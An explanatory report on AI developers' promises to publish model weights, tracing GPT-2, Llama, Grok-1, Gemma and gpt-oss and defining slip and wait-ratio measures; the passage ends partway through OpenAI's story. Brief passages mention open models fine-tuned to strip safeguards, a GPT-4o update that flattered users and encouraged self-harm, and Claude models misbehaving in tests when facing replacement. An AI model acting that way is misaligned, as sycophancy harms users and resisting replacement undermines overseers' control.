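# Corporate promises to open-source older AI models, and whether they were kept

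## What an open-weight release is and how a promise of one can be checked

In an open-weight release, a developer publishes a trained AI model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it responds, as files anyone can download. Some developers publish a model's weights on the day they launch it. Others sell access to their strongest model, keep its weights private, and say they will publish them later, often once a newer model has replaced it. OpenAI, xAI, Meta, Baidu and Alibaba have announced open-weight releases in advance, some with a date. Outsiders can check such a promise by comparing the company's public statement with whether and when the files appeared, but they first have to settle which model the company meant and what would count as delivering it.

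### What the weights are, and why nobody can take them back

A language model turns an input, such as a question, into an output through a very long series of calculations, and the weights are the numbers in those calculations. According to a 2024 report by NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, developers set the weights by training the model on a great many examples until its outputs meet a chosen objective. To use the model, a person also needs its architecture (the layout of the calculations) and inference code (the program that runs it). The weights are the most expensive of these to produce. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by an international group of experts. The weights also take up a lot of storage. The model in Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open,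 The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) has 816 billion parameters, or weights, which would fill 816 gigabytes at one byte each.

Customers of a closed model never handle these numbers. They send requests through a website or an API (a channel that lets other software use the model), and the developer's computers return the answer. Someone who has a copy of the numbers can run the model on their own machines, so a hospital or bank doesn't have to send its data to the developer. They can also fine-tune the model (train it a little further on new material, such as text in a language the developer neglected), quantise it (store the numbers at lower precision so that it fits on smaller hardware), or merge it with another model, and then pass the result on. NTIA notes that such changes typically take far less skill and computing power than training a model from scratch. xAI's download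 page for its Grok 2 model has listed seven fine-tuned versions, ten quantised ones and one merger. xAI's instructions there split the model across eight processors, so being able to download a large model is most useful to people who have a server to run it on.

Anyone who has the weights can also remove a model's safeguards. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that thousands of open-weight text models have been fine-tuned specifically to disable them, and that users can switch off any filter that sits outside the model. The developer cannot recall the weights once they are released. When outside testers found that OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model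 with more than three million downloads a month. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which stops casual users, but people who already have the files can keep sharing them. The French company Mistral AI released Mixtral 8x7B over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls.

A developer can open a closed model at any time but can never close an open one. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) treats this asymmetry as a defining feature of open-weight risk. The asymmetry also means that a company that has promised a release always has some reason to delay it, because it can still publish later but cannot reverse publication.

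Delaying the release of a model's weights can reasonably be defended on safety grounds. Casper and colleagues favour staged deployment, in which the developer first gives partial access, watches for unexpected uses and adjusts its plans before full release. A model that has spent a year as a commercial product has been through a roughly similar process. But the company ran that product behind filters and could ban abusive customers, so it learned little about what people will do with a copy they can retrain. It would learn more from separate tests on deliberately tampered versions.

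### Open weights, open source and the licence

Companies and newspapers often call any downloadable model "open source". The *Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, published by the Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open source software, has stricter requirements. Anyone must be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, and to study, modify and share it. To make this possible, the developer must supply the weights, the complete code used to train and run the system, and "data information", which means enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

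Most published models fall well short of being fully open source. According to the European Open Source AI Index's *Grok 2* entry, the release includes final weights and a model card with usage instructions, but no training code, no information about the training data and no weights for the base model (the version before its last rounds of training). The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* lists the results of a trial of its definition of open source AI. The models that passed were mostly from research groups, including Pythia and OLMo, but Google's older T5 also passed. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed.

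Under the definition, a developer may withhold training data that it cannot lawfully share, provided it describes them fully. *What's the difference between closed, open‑source and open-weight AI?* (Young, 2026) overstates this requirement by listing the training data themselves as a key element. The security writer Bruce Schneier argues in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”* that the requirement is far too lax. He considers the training data to be the source code of a neural network, so a definition that lets them stay secret makes no sense to him. The Initiative replies that engineers do not necessarily use the original data when they modify a trained model, and that a stricter rule would shut open source out of fields such as medicine. This dispute matters little for judging company promises, since both sides agree that Meta's Llama models are open source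 in name only. When an executive promises to "open-source" a model, this realistically means that the company will publish the weights. A test that also required training code and data would fail nearly every promise over vocabulary, and would hide the difference between companies that published something and companies that published nothing.

The licence decides who may lawfully use the files. The most common permissive choice is the *Apache License 2.0* (2004), reproduced in SPDX, a catalogue of software licences. It grants everyone a perpetual, worldwide, free and irrevocable right to copy, modify and distribute the work. People who redistribute it must include the licence, mark the files they changed and keep the existing notices. Anyone who sues over patents in the work loses the patent rights that came with it. The licence does not limit commercial use or the size of the user's business,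 and it does not prevent a rival from using the model to train its own.

Custom licences take some of this away. Young reports that open source groups read the terms of Meta's first LLaMA, released in February 2023, as a ban on commercial reuse. According to Tech Newsday's *Meta’s Llama 2 license falls short of open source definition* (2023), Llama 2 had looser terms, but nobody could use it to train other language models, and any service with more than 700 million monthly users needed a special licence from Meta. Open Source Initiative's *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source* adds that later versions shut out people in the European Union. The licence that xAI (2025) attached to Grok 2 bars training other general-purpose models and can be revoked. Users would still have their copies after a revocation, but a business that cares about the law would have to stop using them. These terms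 may hardly matter to a hobbyist, but they can determine whether the release is of any use to a start-up that wants to build on the model.

### Which model the company is publishing

A developer's flagship is the strongest model it offers to customers at a given time. "Company X open-sources its AI" can mean that the company has published its current flagship, a former flagship, or a smaller model that it built for open release and never sold as its best. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, published the weights of R1 in January 2025, when R1 was its strongest reasoning model and performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several tests. xAI published Grok 2.5 (labeled "Grok 2" on the download page) after newer Grok models had replaced it. OpenAI built gpt-oss-120b and a smaller version of it for open release.

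How much a company gives up by publishing a model's weights depends on whether the model is a current flagship, a former flagship or purpose-built. Publishing a current flagship gives competitors the product the company is selling. A former flagship has already earned most of what it will earn, and its lag, the time between its first launch as a product and the publication of its weights, roughly indicates how outdated it is. The lag for a purpose-built model is often zero, but that doesn't indicate how strong the model is, because the developer chose how strong to make it.

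Press reports blur these cases, partly because companies announce them together. On 10 August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer, a family of small models for laptops, and promised in the same announcement to publish the weights of its more powerful Muse Spark 1.2. Fortune (2026) called the laptop models "open-source", and Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* reported that Muse Spark 1.2 would "also go open source". Meta published the larger model's weights on 15 October under a new name, Muse Spark Open, and only titles such as PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) make it clear that this is the same model. By then Meta's developer site already had a page for *Muse Spark 1.3*. Meta's headline, "the most capable US open-weight model to date", compares the release with other American open-weight models but not with Muse Spark 1.3.

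### What counts as a promise, and as keeping it

A dated promise is a public statement that a company will release a named model by a given date or within a stated time. A conditional promise ties the release to another event, typically the model's successor becoming stable. A statement of hope, such as "we hope to open-source future versions", names no model and no date.

Outsiders can measure whether a promise is late only if it has a date. A conditional promise falls due when its condition is met, but if the company alone decides whether its new model is "stable", nobody else can tell when it should have released the old one. A statement of hope is almost impossible to break. When Meta launched the first Muse model as a closed product in April 2026, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the Muse family would include new open source models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's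 Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). Releasing a single small model at any later time would have satisfied that statement.

In practice, promises are harder to classify because executives often use vague phrases. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) gave the timing for Muse Spark 1.2 as "in the next few weeks". That is a loosely dated promise, but one reader will take it to mean three weeks and another six. If a promise names a month or a season, the fair deadline is the last day of that period. For a vaguer span, it is better to check whether the promise was kept under both a short and a long reading than to assume a precise date.

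Once its deadline has passed, a dated promise can have one of five outcomes. The company kept it on time if the named model's weights were public by the deadline, and kept it late if they appeared afterwards. It kept the promise in part if it left out something it had specified, for instance by publishing only one of two models or by choosing a narrower licence than it had announced. The promise is superseded if the company never released the named model because it published or announced a newer one instead, even if users may prefer the newer one. The promise is overdue if the company has neither released the model nor published or announced a replacement. An overdue promise can change status, since the company could still release the model late or drop it for a successor.

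### Slip and wait ratio

Two figures describe how late a release was. Slip is the time between the promised release date and the actual one. The wait ratio is the actual wait divided by the promised wait, both counted from the day of the promise.

```
slip       = actual date - promised date
wait ratio = (actual date - date of statement) / (promised date - date of statement)
           = 1 + slip / promised wait
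```

A release on the deadline has a slip of zero and a wait ratio of 1. An early release has a negative slip and a ratio below 1. If the company later announces a new date, both figures still use the original statement and deadline. Otherwise, a developer could avoid ever being counted as late by postponing each deadline before it passed.

Suppose a developer promises on 1 March 2026 to publish model A within 30 days, model B within 180 days and model C within 90 days. A and B each come out 30 days late, and C is still unpublished on 5 December 2026.

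| Model | Promised date | Actual date | Slip | Wait ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 31 March | 30 April | 30 days | 60 / 30 = 2.0 |
| B | 28 August | 27 September | 30 days | 210 / 180 = 1.17 |
| C | 30 May | none by 5 December | at least 189 days | at least 279 / 90 = 3.1 |

A and B have the same slip, but people waited twice as long as promised for A and only a sixth longer than promised for B. However, the ratio makes short promises look bad, because a one-week delay doubles a one-week wait. It is also sensitive to how vague wording is read. Reading "a few weeks" as three weeks instead of six doubles the ratio but adds only 21 days to the slip.

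Both of C's figures are lower bounds that rise every day until the model is released. If the developer published C on 31 December, its slip would be 215 days and its ratio about 3.4. Leaving C out until then would understate the developer's delays, since the average slip is 30 days for A and B but at least 83 for all three. A superseded promise will never have a release date, so it has no final slip or wait ratio. An honest tally has to list it beside the averages as a promise that the company did not keep.

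## Early releases and promises, 2019 to 2024

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but declined to publish its weights. The model could continue an opening line with paragraphs of coherent prose. OpenAI explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that people could use such a model to produce misleading news, spam and abuse in bulk, or to impersonate others online. It published a much smaller version for researchers and said it would discuss the strategy publicly again in six months, but it did not say it would ever publish the full model.

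### GPT-2 in four steps

OpenAI settled on a full release gradually, making firmer statements about the full model with each release. According to MIT Technology Review, it changed its position in May to a "staged release", in which it would publish larger and larger versions until it reached the full one. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's own report on the process, counts the small February model as the first stage, but OpenAI had not committed to a second stage when it released that model.

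| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | OpenAI's position on the full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | Withheld, with no plan to publish |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Hoped that research would give it the confidence to publish larger versions |
| August | 774 million | 50% | Planned to publish "in a few months", unless misuse or its partners' findings changed this |
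| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | Published |

The August statement was a loosely dated promise with two exceptions, and OpenAI kept it on 5 November. Solaiman and colleagues gave two reasons for the nine-month wait: it let OpenAI learn from the smaller versions before deciding on the larger ones, and it gave the public time to become a little less trusting of what they read.

OpenAI's staff monitored online forums for signs of misuse. They found people talking about misusing GPT-2, but few explicit plans and no clear sharing of malicious code. In November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". But a team at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, which the company thought too low to rely on alone. Research at Cornell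 University favoured release, because it indicated that publishing the full model would make fake text only slightly more convincing. People rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version that was already public.

The lack of visible misuse is weak evidence that GPT-2 was safe, because Solaiman and colleagues said they could not easily observe governments or sophisticated criminals. A better argument for publishing the model was that withholding it protected people less and less as others built similar models. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters.

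Outsiders disagreed about the delay from the start. The EFF, a digital rights group, thought it was risky to hint at dangers without giving evidence for them. The magazine The Gradient published both *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* and *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*. The second essay defended the decision, arguing that AI research could make sustainable progress only if developers considered how people might misuse what they released.

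In May 2019 OpenAI described staged release as a way to publish GPT-2 "and hopefully future releases". But it kept GPT-3, the 2020 successor, closed, and Meta's paper *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) still listed GPT-3 among the closed models three years later. Staged releases could also fail through leaks. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, planning to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days, according to Irene Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

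### Meta's missing model and its largest one

Meta published Llama 2 on 18 July 2023 in three sizes, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. It had also trained a 34-billion version, but Touvron and colleagues explained in a footnote that Meta was delaying its release because of "a lack of time to sufficiently red team", that is, to test the model by attacking it. The 34-billion model had taken nearly a third of the computing time Meta spent on pretraining the family. It scored 62.6% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 54.8% for the 13-billion model and 68.9% for the 70-billion one. Meta probably did not hold the 34-billion model back for being too capable, since it published the stronger 70-billion model at once.

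The word "delaying" implies a later release, but Meta never released the model. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, still listed it as closed in December 2026 (*Llama 2-34B*). In August 2023 Meta did release Code Llama, which included a 34-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 specialised for programming rather than general use. Meta reported that this version matched ChatGPT on two coding tests. Meta had set no deadline for the general-purpose model and launched Llama 3 in April 2024 without mentioning it, so the promise is best classed as superseded.

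On 18 April 2024, Meta (2024) released versions of Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and said its largest models, with over 400 billion, were still training. It said it would release "multiple models with new capabilities" over the coming months, but it did not say that these would include the largest or that their weights would be public. Some readers took this as a promise anyway. The AI newsletter Interconnects, in *Llama 3*, described the 400-billion-parameter model as "coming soon". Fortune first reported that Meta had decided to open the model, then corrected the story. The corrected version, Goldman (2024), *As Meta debuts its Llama 3 model*, says Meta would decide "whether and how" to release the model after safety testing.

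Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B on 23 July 2024, 96 days after the April announcement. Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B* ranks it second of the 67 models that the group was tracking at the time of release, with the same overall score as GPT-4o, which OpenAI had launched ten weeks earlier. The model was Meta's current flagship, and the company did not first run it as a closed product for months, although Tom's Guide's *Meta is about to launch its biggest Llama model yet* reported that some WhatsApp beta testers could try it before the release. SiliconANGLE's *Meta introduces Llama 3.1, its biggest and best open-source AI model* reported that the licence now let developers use Llama's outputs to improve other models, which the Llama 2 terms had ruled out.

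### Zuckerberg's reasons and reservations

Zuckerberg published an essay in favour of open source AI alongside Llama 3.1. His main reasons concerned Meta's own position. In a passage quoted in TechRadar's *Mark Zuckerberg claims open-source is 'necessary for a positive AI future'*, he wrote that the company must always have access to the best technology without being locked into a competitor's closed system that limits what it can build. He had Apple in mind, and called its control over what Meta could offer on phones a major reason for his view. He also compared Llama to Linux, the free operating system that became an industry standard. He argued that for Llama to become one too, Meta's models would have to be open "generation after generation", a phrase reported in Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple’s ‘Constrained’ Platform Is the ‘Major Reason’*.

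That phrase describes what Meta's strategy would require and names no model or date, so it doesn't commit Meta to opening every future Llama, though it sounds as if it does. Zuckerberg had been more careful three months earlier, on the day Llama 3 came out, when he told the Dwarkesh Podcast that he hadn't "committed to releasing every single thing that we do". He said Meta would keep a model closed if its abilities changed in kind and Meta felt that opening it would be irresponsible. He declined to name an ability that would cross this line, saying that what mattered was whether Meta could mitigate the bad behaviour it found. The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, pointed out that anyone with the weights can train the mitigations away. Zuckerberg agreed that this was an issue, but worried more about an untrustworthy government or company having a much stronger AI than everyone else.

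Patel then asked whether Meta would open a model that had cost $10 billion to develop, assuming it was completely safe. "As long as it's helping us then yeah", Zuckerberg replied. He said Meta expected to spend tens of billions of dollars or more on AI, so it would save billions if outsiders worked out how to run its models 10% more cheaply. He also said Meta would not be giving away much of an advantage while rivals had competitive models. He noted that Meta tended to open its infrastructure, such as its server designs, and to keep products such as Instagram closed.

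By this reasoning, a company gives up least by being open when it is level with its rivals or behind them, and gives up more if it pulls ahead or starts to treat the model as a product. It was therefore foreseeable in 2024 that either change might end the policy. Zuckerberg's emphasis shifted a year later, when he wrote that Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open-source", as Nolan (2025) reported in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*. By August 2026 he was again calling open source the better path, according to Fortune (2026).

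### Grok-1

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, launched its Grok chatbot in November 2023. In an interview late that year, Lex Fridman asked Musk about the pros and cons of open-sourcing base models. Musk said he was generally in favour, "perhaps with a slight time delay, I don't know, six months even", according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*. He was talking about AI models in general and did not promise to publish Grok, so the remark is at most a statement of hope. He also wondered aloud what people would do with a giant file of numbers. There was very little code in such a model, he said, and most of the software work lay in selecting the data.

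Musk made a real promise on Monday 11 March 2024, when he wrote on X: "This week, @xAI will open source Grok" (quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk’s xAI to open-source its Grok language model*, 2024). He had sued OpenAI a few days earlier, accusing it of breaking a commitment to make its major advances freely available, and keeping Grok closed would have made that complaint awkward. He did not specify in the post which version of Grok xAI would release, which files it would publish or under what licence.

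xAI published the weights on Sunday 17 March. If the week ends on Sunday, the release was on time. Someone who expected it by Friday would count a slip of two days and a wait ratio of 1.5. The lag since the chatbot's launch was about four months, shorter than the six Musk had floated.

xAI's *Open Release of Grok-1* (2024) describes a model with 314 billion parameters. It has a mixture-of-experts design, which means that the model contains several sub-networks, in this case eight, and uses only two of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). The licence was Apache 2.0, far more generous than Meta's terms at the time. What xAI published, however, was the raw base model as it stood at the end of pretraining in October 2023, with no training in holding a conversation. The version behind the chatbot had gone through that training, and xAI kept it private.

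The release also left out the training data, which xAI described only as "a large amount of text data", and the live connection to posts on X, as the business news site Verdict noted. The code in xAI's repository could load and run the model but not train it, and the company warned that part of the code was inefficient because it was written to check that the model worked correctly. According to the Vector Institute's *xAI just released a 314B MoE model called Grok-1. So what?*, users needed eight processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each and should not have expected the model to chat well without more training.

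The newsletter Data Phoenix concluded that xAI had "partly lived up to the promise", which seems fair. Musk had promised Grok, which most people knew as a chatbot. The release gave researchers and companies able to do their own fine-tuning a very large model with almost no legal restrictions, but other people could not use it as a chatbot.

### What observers could reasonably have believed at the end of 2024

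By the end of 2024, OpenAI and xAI had each made one promise with a rough date. OpenAI said "in a few months" and xAI said "this week", and both published roughly on schedule. Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to estimate a probability from so few cases. It adds one to the successes and two to the trials, so two kept promises out of two give (2 + 1) / (2 + 2), or a 75% chance that a company would keep the next one.

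The estimate depends on later promises resembling these two, and there were already reasons to doubt that they would. Both promises concerned models that were already finished, and both came due within days or a few months, too soon for the company's plans to change much. Neither required a company to release a product it was selling, since OpenAI had never sold GPT-2 and xAI kept the chat version of Grok. A promise to publish a commercial model a year later, once its successor was ready, would be harder to keep, and none of these three developers had yet kept one.

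Undated statements did not reliably predict whether a company would release a model. Meta had described the 34-billion-parameter Llama 2 as delayed and never published it, yet it released the 405-billion-parameter model after expressly declining to commit to doing so. Meta's interests were a better guide to that second decision, because it wanted Llama to become a standard and had little to lose by giving it away. An observer could reasonably have expected the next Llama to be open too, while treating "generation after generation" as a forecast that depended on Meta keeping the same strategy. OpenAI had published GPT-2 as planned and then kept GPT-3 closed, so it was unsafe to assume more than that. Musk's six months likewise gave a rough idea of when xAI might publish its next Grok model, but did not justify calling the company late if it took longer.

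## Google's Gemma models, 2024 to 2026

Google sells access to its Gemini models and keeps their weights private. It has never published the weights of a Gemini flagship, current or former, or promised to. Since February 2024 it has released four generations of a separate family of smaller open models, called Gemma, without any standing commitment to release more. In July 2026 Google's page on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, listed open models such as Gemma and AlphaGenome (which analyses DNA), but no version of Gemini.

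### Releases and licences

The table covers the main line of general-purpose Gemma models, with sizes in billions of parameters.

| Date | Release | Sizes | Licence | Google's flagship that day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 February 2024 | Gemma | 2, 7 | Google's own terms | Gemini 1.0 Ultra |
| 27 June 2024 | Gemma 2 | 9, 27 | Google's own terms | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| 31 July 2024 | Gemma 2, small version | 2 | Google's own terms | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
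| 12 March 2025 | Gemma 3 | 1, 4, 12, 27 | Google's own terms | Gemini 2.0 Pro (experimental) |
| 26 June 2025 | Gemma 3n, for phones | 2, 4 (effective) | Google's own terms | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| 14 August 2025 | Gemma 3 270M | 0.27 | Google's own terms | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| 2 April 2026 | Gemma 4 | 2.3, 4.5 (effective), 26, 31 | Apache 2.0 | Gemini 3 series |
| 3 June 2026 | Gemma 4 12B | 12 | Apache 2.0 | Gemini 3 series |

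The first release date comes from Google's *Gemma releases* (2024), and the Gemma 2 dates come from TechTarget. "Effective" sizes leave out some lookup tables that hold extra numbers for each token. Including these tables, the two smallest Gemma 4 models have about 5 and 8 billion parameters. Gemma's version numbers do not match Gemini's. Gemma 3 drew on the research behind Gemini 2.0, according to 9to5Google's *Google announces Gemma 3 as ’world’s best single-accelerator model’* (2025). Engadget's *Google releases Gemma 4, a family of open models* notes that Gemma 4 drew on the research behind Gemini 3, whose Pro version came out at the end of 2025.

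The largest Gemma model has hardly grown since June 2024, because Google sizes the models to run on machines its users own. *Gemma 4*, Google's launch announcement, states that the 26- and 31-billion-parameter models each fit on a single processor with 80 gigabytes of memory.

Google also adapts Gemma for particular jobs, such as translation and reading medical images. In June 2026 it released DiffusionGemma, an experimental 26-billion-parameter model that writes whole blocks of text at once instead of one token at a time (gihyo.jp, 2026). The newest variant, CellGemma, predicts how cells respond to drugs. *Google DeepMind Releases CellGemma, an Open Model for Cell Drug Response* (Razzaq, 2026) covered it at the start of December. Google built CellGemma on Gemma 4, which is still the current generation according to Google DeepMind's documentation, *Google Gemma Open Models*.

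Google released the first three generations of Gemma under its own terms of use. The terms banned harmful uses, which is one reason the company preferred to call Gemma an "open model" rather than "open source", according to Fortune (2024). Google did not copy the Llama 2 rule that excluded Meta's largest competitors. But anyone who distributed a modified Gemma had to apply Google's restrictions to it, and Google reserved the right to restrict any use it reasonably believed broke them.

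Google switched to the Apache 2.0 licence with Gemma 4 on 2 April 2026. The Next Web's *Google launches Gemma 4* (2026) called this a significant shift, and The Decoder's *Google's Gemma 4 is now available with Apache 2.0 licensing* confirms that no earlier Gemma generation had used that licence. Google said it was responding to feedback from developers. Competition probably also played a part. Interconnects' *Gemma 4 and what makes an open model succeed* argues that Chinese developers had set the standard for permissive licences over the previous year or two and American companies were now following them.

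Gemma 4 still does not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI, because Google's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes the training data only in outline, as web documents, code, images and audio from before January 2025.

### How Google makes a small model from a large one

Google trains most Gemma models by distillation, a method in which a small model (the student) learns from the outputs of a larger one (the teacher). In ordinary pretraining, a model reads a passage, gives a probability to every token that could come next, and then receives the token that actually came next. The training program adjusts the weights to make that token more likely. Google's paper *Gemma 2* (2024) explains how distillation changes this:

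1. The teacher reads a passage and gives a probability to each possible next token.
2. The student reads the same passage and gives its own probabilities.
3. The training program calculates how poorly the student's probabilities match the teacher's.
4. It adjusts the student's weights slightly to improve the match, leaves the teacher's weights alone, and moves on to the next token.

The quantity that the program tries to make as small as possible in the third step is

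```
loss = - sum over all tokens x of  P_T(x | c) * log P_S(x | c)
```

where `c` is the passage so far, `P_T` is the teacher's probability and `P_S` is the student's. Suppose the passage is "The cat slept on the". The teacher gives "sofa" 60%, "floor" 30% and "roof" 10%, while the student gives them 50%, 25% and 25%. The loss, using natural logarithms, is 0.97. It would fall to its minimum of 0.90 if the student matched the teacher exactly. If the original text continued with "sofa", ordinary training would only push the student towards "sofa". The teacher's probabilities also carry the information that "floor" is three times as likely as "roof", so the student learns more from each token.

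Google tested how much distillation helps by training two versions of a 2-billion-parameter model, each on 500 billion tokens. The version trained without distillation averaged 60.3 on three benchmarks, and the version that learned from a 7-billion-parameter teacher model averaged 67.7. For Gemma 2, Google distilled the 2- and 9-billion-parameter models but not the 27-billion-parameter one.

Google trained every size of Gemma 3 by distillation. According to its *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), the program compared only a sample of 256 of the 262,000 tokens in the vocabulary at each step, favouring those to which the teacher model gave higher probabilities. It set the teacher's probabilities for all other tokens to zero and rescaled the remaining 256 to add up to one. Google used distillation again when it later trained the models to follow instructions.

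Google's Gemma 2 paper refers to distilling "from 27B to 9B", which suggests that the largest Gemma 2 model taught the middle one. The common assumption that the teacher was Gemini therefore seems at best partly right for Gemma 2. A Gemini model more likely taught Gemma 3, since even the largest Gemma 3 model had a teacher, but Google did not name it. Google describes Gemma 4's pretraining as similar to Gemma 3's. Google also says it trained the later 12-billion-parameter model "from scratch" with a new design that takes in images and sound more directly, so it is unclear whether that model had a teacher.

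A distilled model has its own weights, whichever teacher model was used to train it, and they differ from the teacher's in number and usually in arrangement. Someone who downloads Gemma cannot recover Gemini from it. Google can fairly describe the two as related, because they share elements including research and the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens). But a Gemma model is new when Google publishes it, so it belongs with the purpose-built models and not with retired flagships such as Grok 2.5.

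The Gemma and Gemini families are closest in their smallest models. Google invited Android developers to build on the smallest Gemma 4 models so that their software would also work with Gemini Nano 4, its closed model for phones. However, Gemini Nano has never been Google's flagship.

### Why Google publishes Gemma and keeps Gemini closed

Google has said much more about why it publishes Gemma than about why it keeps Gemini closed. In *Gemma* (2024), its first paper on the models, it called open-sourcing a driver of science and "a responsible practice in most circumstances", and hoped outsiders would use the models for safety research. It also pointed to its record of publishing research, including BERT and T5. Those were among the leading language models when Google published them, so the company used to openly release work much closer to its best.

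The later explanations focus more on developers and on Google itself. *Inside the Gemmaverse* (Farabet and Lacombe, 2026) describes the goal as helping developers build AI applications anywhere, and reports that Gemma had passed a billion downloads by August 2026. Its examples include satellites that analyse images in orbit and an Indian government health app that puts medical reports into a standard format. *Gemma 4* (Google, 2026), a post on the company's open source blog, says that open technology is good for Google as well as for its users and the world.

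The Gemma 4 launch announcement shows Google's commercial interest more clearly. In it, Google said that Gemma complements Gemini by giving developers both open and proprietary tools, and directed people who outgrow their own hardware to Google Cloud. A developer who starts with a free Gemma model may later pay Google for computing power or for Gemini. This resembles Zuckerberg's distinction between infrastructure and products.

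Google acknowledged in the Gemma 3 report that publishing weights is irreversible. It said it would share Gemma models only when it was confident that the benefits significantly outweighed the foreseeable risks, and it repeated this test for Gemma 4. It expected Gemma 3 to have a "negligible effect" on overall risk because larger and more powerful open models already existed. Gemma 4 was also smaller and less powerful than some other open models. In June 2026, at least seven open models with more than 700 billion parameters each ranked above the largest Gemma 4 on Arena, a site where people compare answers without knowing which model wrote them.

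The same argument would have applied to some old Gemini models. Google reported in March 2025 that Gemma 3 27B was comparable to Gemini 1.5 Pro, its flagship of the previous summer. If Google could safely publish Gemma 3 27B, danger alone is unlikely to have kept it from publishing Gemini 1.5 Pro. Commercial reasons are more likely. Competitors would learn a good deal from a former flagship's weights about how Google builds the models it sells, and the model would probably be too big for the phones and laptops that Gemma is meant for. Google has not given either reason publicly, so this is a guess.

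Google has a practical reason to prefer small models, because it can clear them for release with less safety testing. It explained in the Gemma 3 report that thorough tests of a more capable model often give enough assurance about a weaker one, so it ran a shorter set of tests on Gemma 3 and kept its most detailed checks for models that might pose a higher risk. This reasoning is weaker for open weights than for a hosted product because users can retrain open weights.

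### How regular the releases have been

Gemma 2 came 4.2 months after the first Gemma, Gemma 3 came 8.5 months after that, and Gemma 4 took another 12.7 months. The gaps average 8.4 months, but each was about 130 days longer than the one before. Google also released variants and extra sizes between these versions, so it rarely went more than a few months without a Gemma release.

With only three gaps between generations, it is hard to predict when a fifth might appear. By 5 December 2026, 8.1 months had passed since Gemma 4. The next generation would arrive in mid-December 2026 if the gap matched the average, in late April 2027 if it matched the last one, and around the end of August 2027 if it grew by a further 130 days. Google would not be breaking its word if it missed all three dates.

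Google gave a release date for one generation. In May 2024, it announced Gemma 2 and said the 27-billion-parameter model would arrive in June. It kept that promise, releasing the model on 27 June. The promise was easy to keep because the model was new, Google had designed it to give away, and the announcement came only about six weeks before the release.

Gemma's history is still useful to someone deciding whether to build on it. Google has kept releasing Gemma models for almost three years, and its licence has become more permissive. But the company could stop after Gemma 4, or return to its own licence terms for the next generation. Either way, existing users would keep the Gemma 4 weights and an irrevocable licence to use them.

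### Anthropic's promise to keep its old weights

In November 2025 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, promised to preserve the weights of every model it had publicly released, and of any model it used significantly inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. The promise does not involve publishing the weights. Anthropic explained that some users value a particular model and that researchers can learn from old ones. It was also concerned that some Claude models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement, and that the models might have interests that matter morally.

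Anthropic has not published any of these weights. After retiring Claude Opus 3 in January 2026, it kept the model available to paying users, but on servers it controls.

A promise to preserve weights is much harder to check than a promise to publish them, because only Anthropic and people it gives access to can confirm that it still has the files for an early Claude. Preserving the weights keeps a later release possible, but Anthropic has not said that it intends to release them.

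## OpenAI's delayed open-weight model, 2025 to 2026

OpenAI published no open-weight language model for almost six years after GPT-2. In March 2025 it promised one "in the coming months". After two postponements, it released two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August. OpenAI had built both for open release, as Google does with Gemma, so the release did not open any model it already sold.

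### From a remark on Reddit to a promise

On 31 January 2025, six of OpenAI's leaders took questions on Reddit. DeepSeek had published R1 earlier that month, and its app had just displaced ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app. A user asked whether OpenAI would consider releasing some model weights. Sam Altman, the chief executive, replied that the company was discussing it and added, "i personally think we have been on the wrong side of history here". He wrote that OpenAI needed "a different open source strategy", but that not everyone there agreed and it was not the "current highest priority" (Sherrer, *Sam Altman Says OpenAI Has Been on “The Wrong Side of History”*, 2025).

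Kevin Weil, the chief product officer, added that OpenAI had done this "in the past with previous models" and was "def considering doing more of it". Business Today (2025) reported that the company might open-source older models that were no longer cutting-edge. Weil may have meant that, or only that OpenAI had published models before. Either way, he was only expressing a hope, since he named no model and no date. This seems to be the closest OpenAI has come to promising the weights of a retired product.

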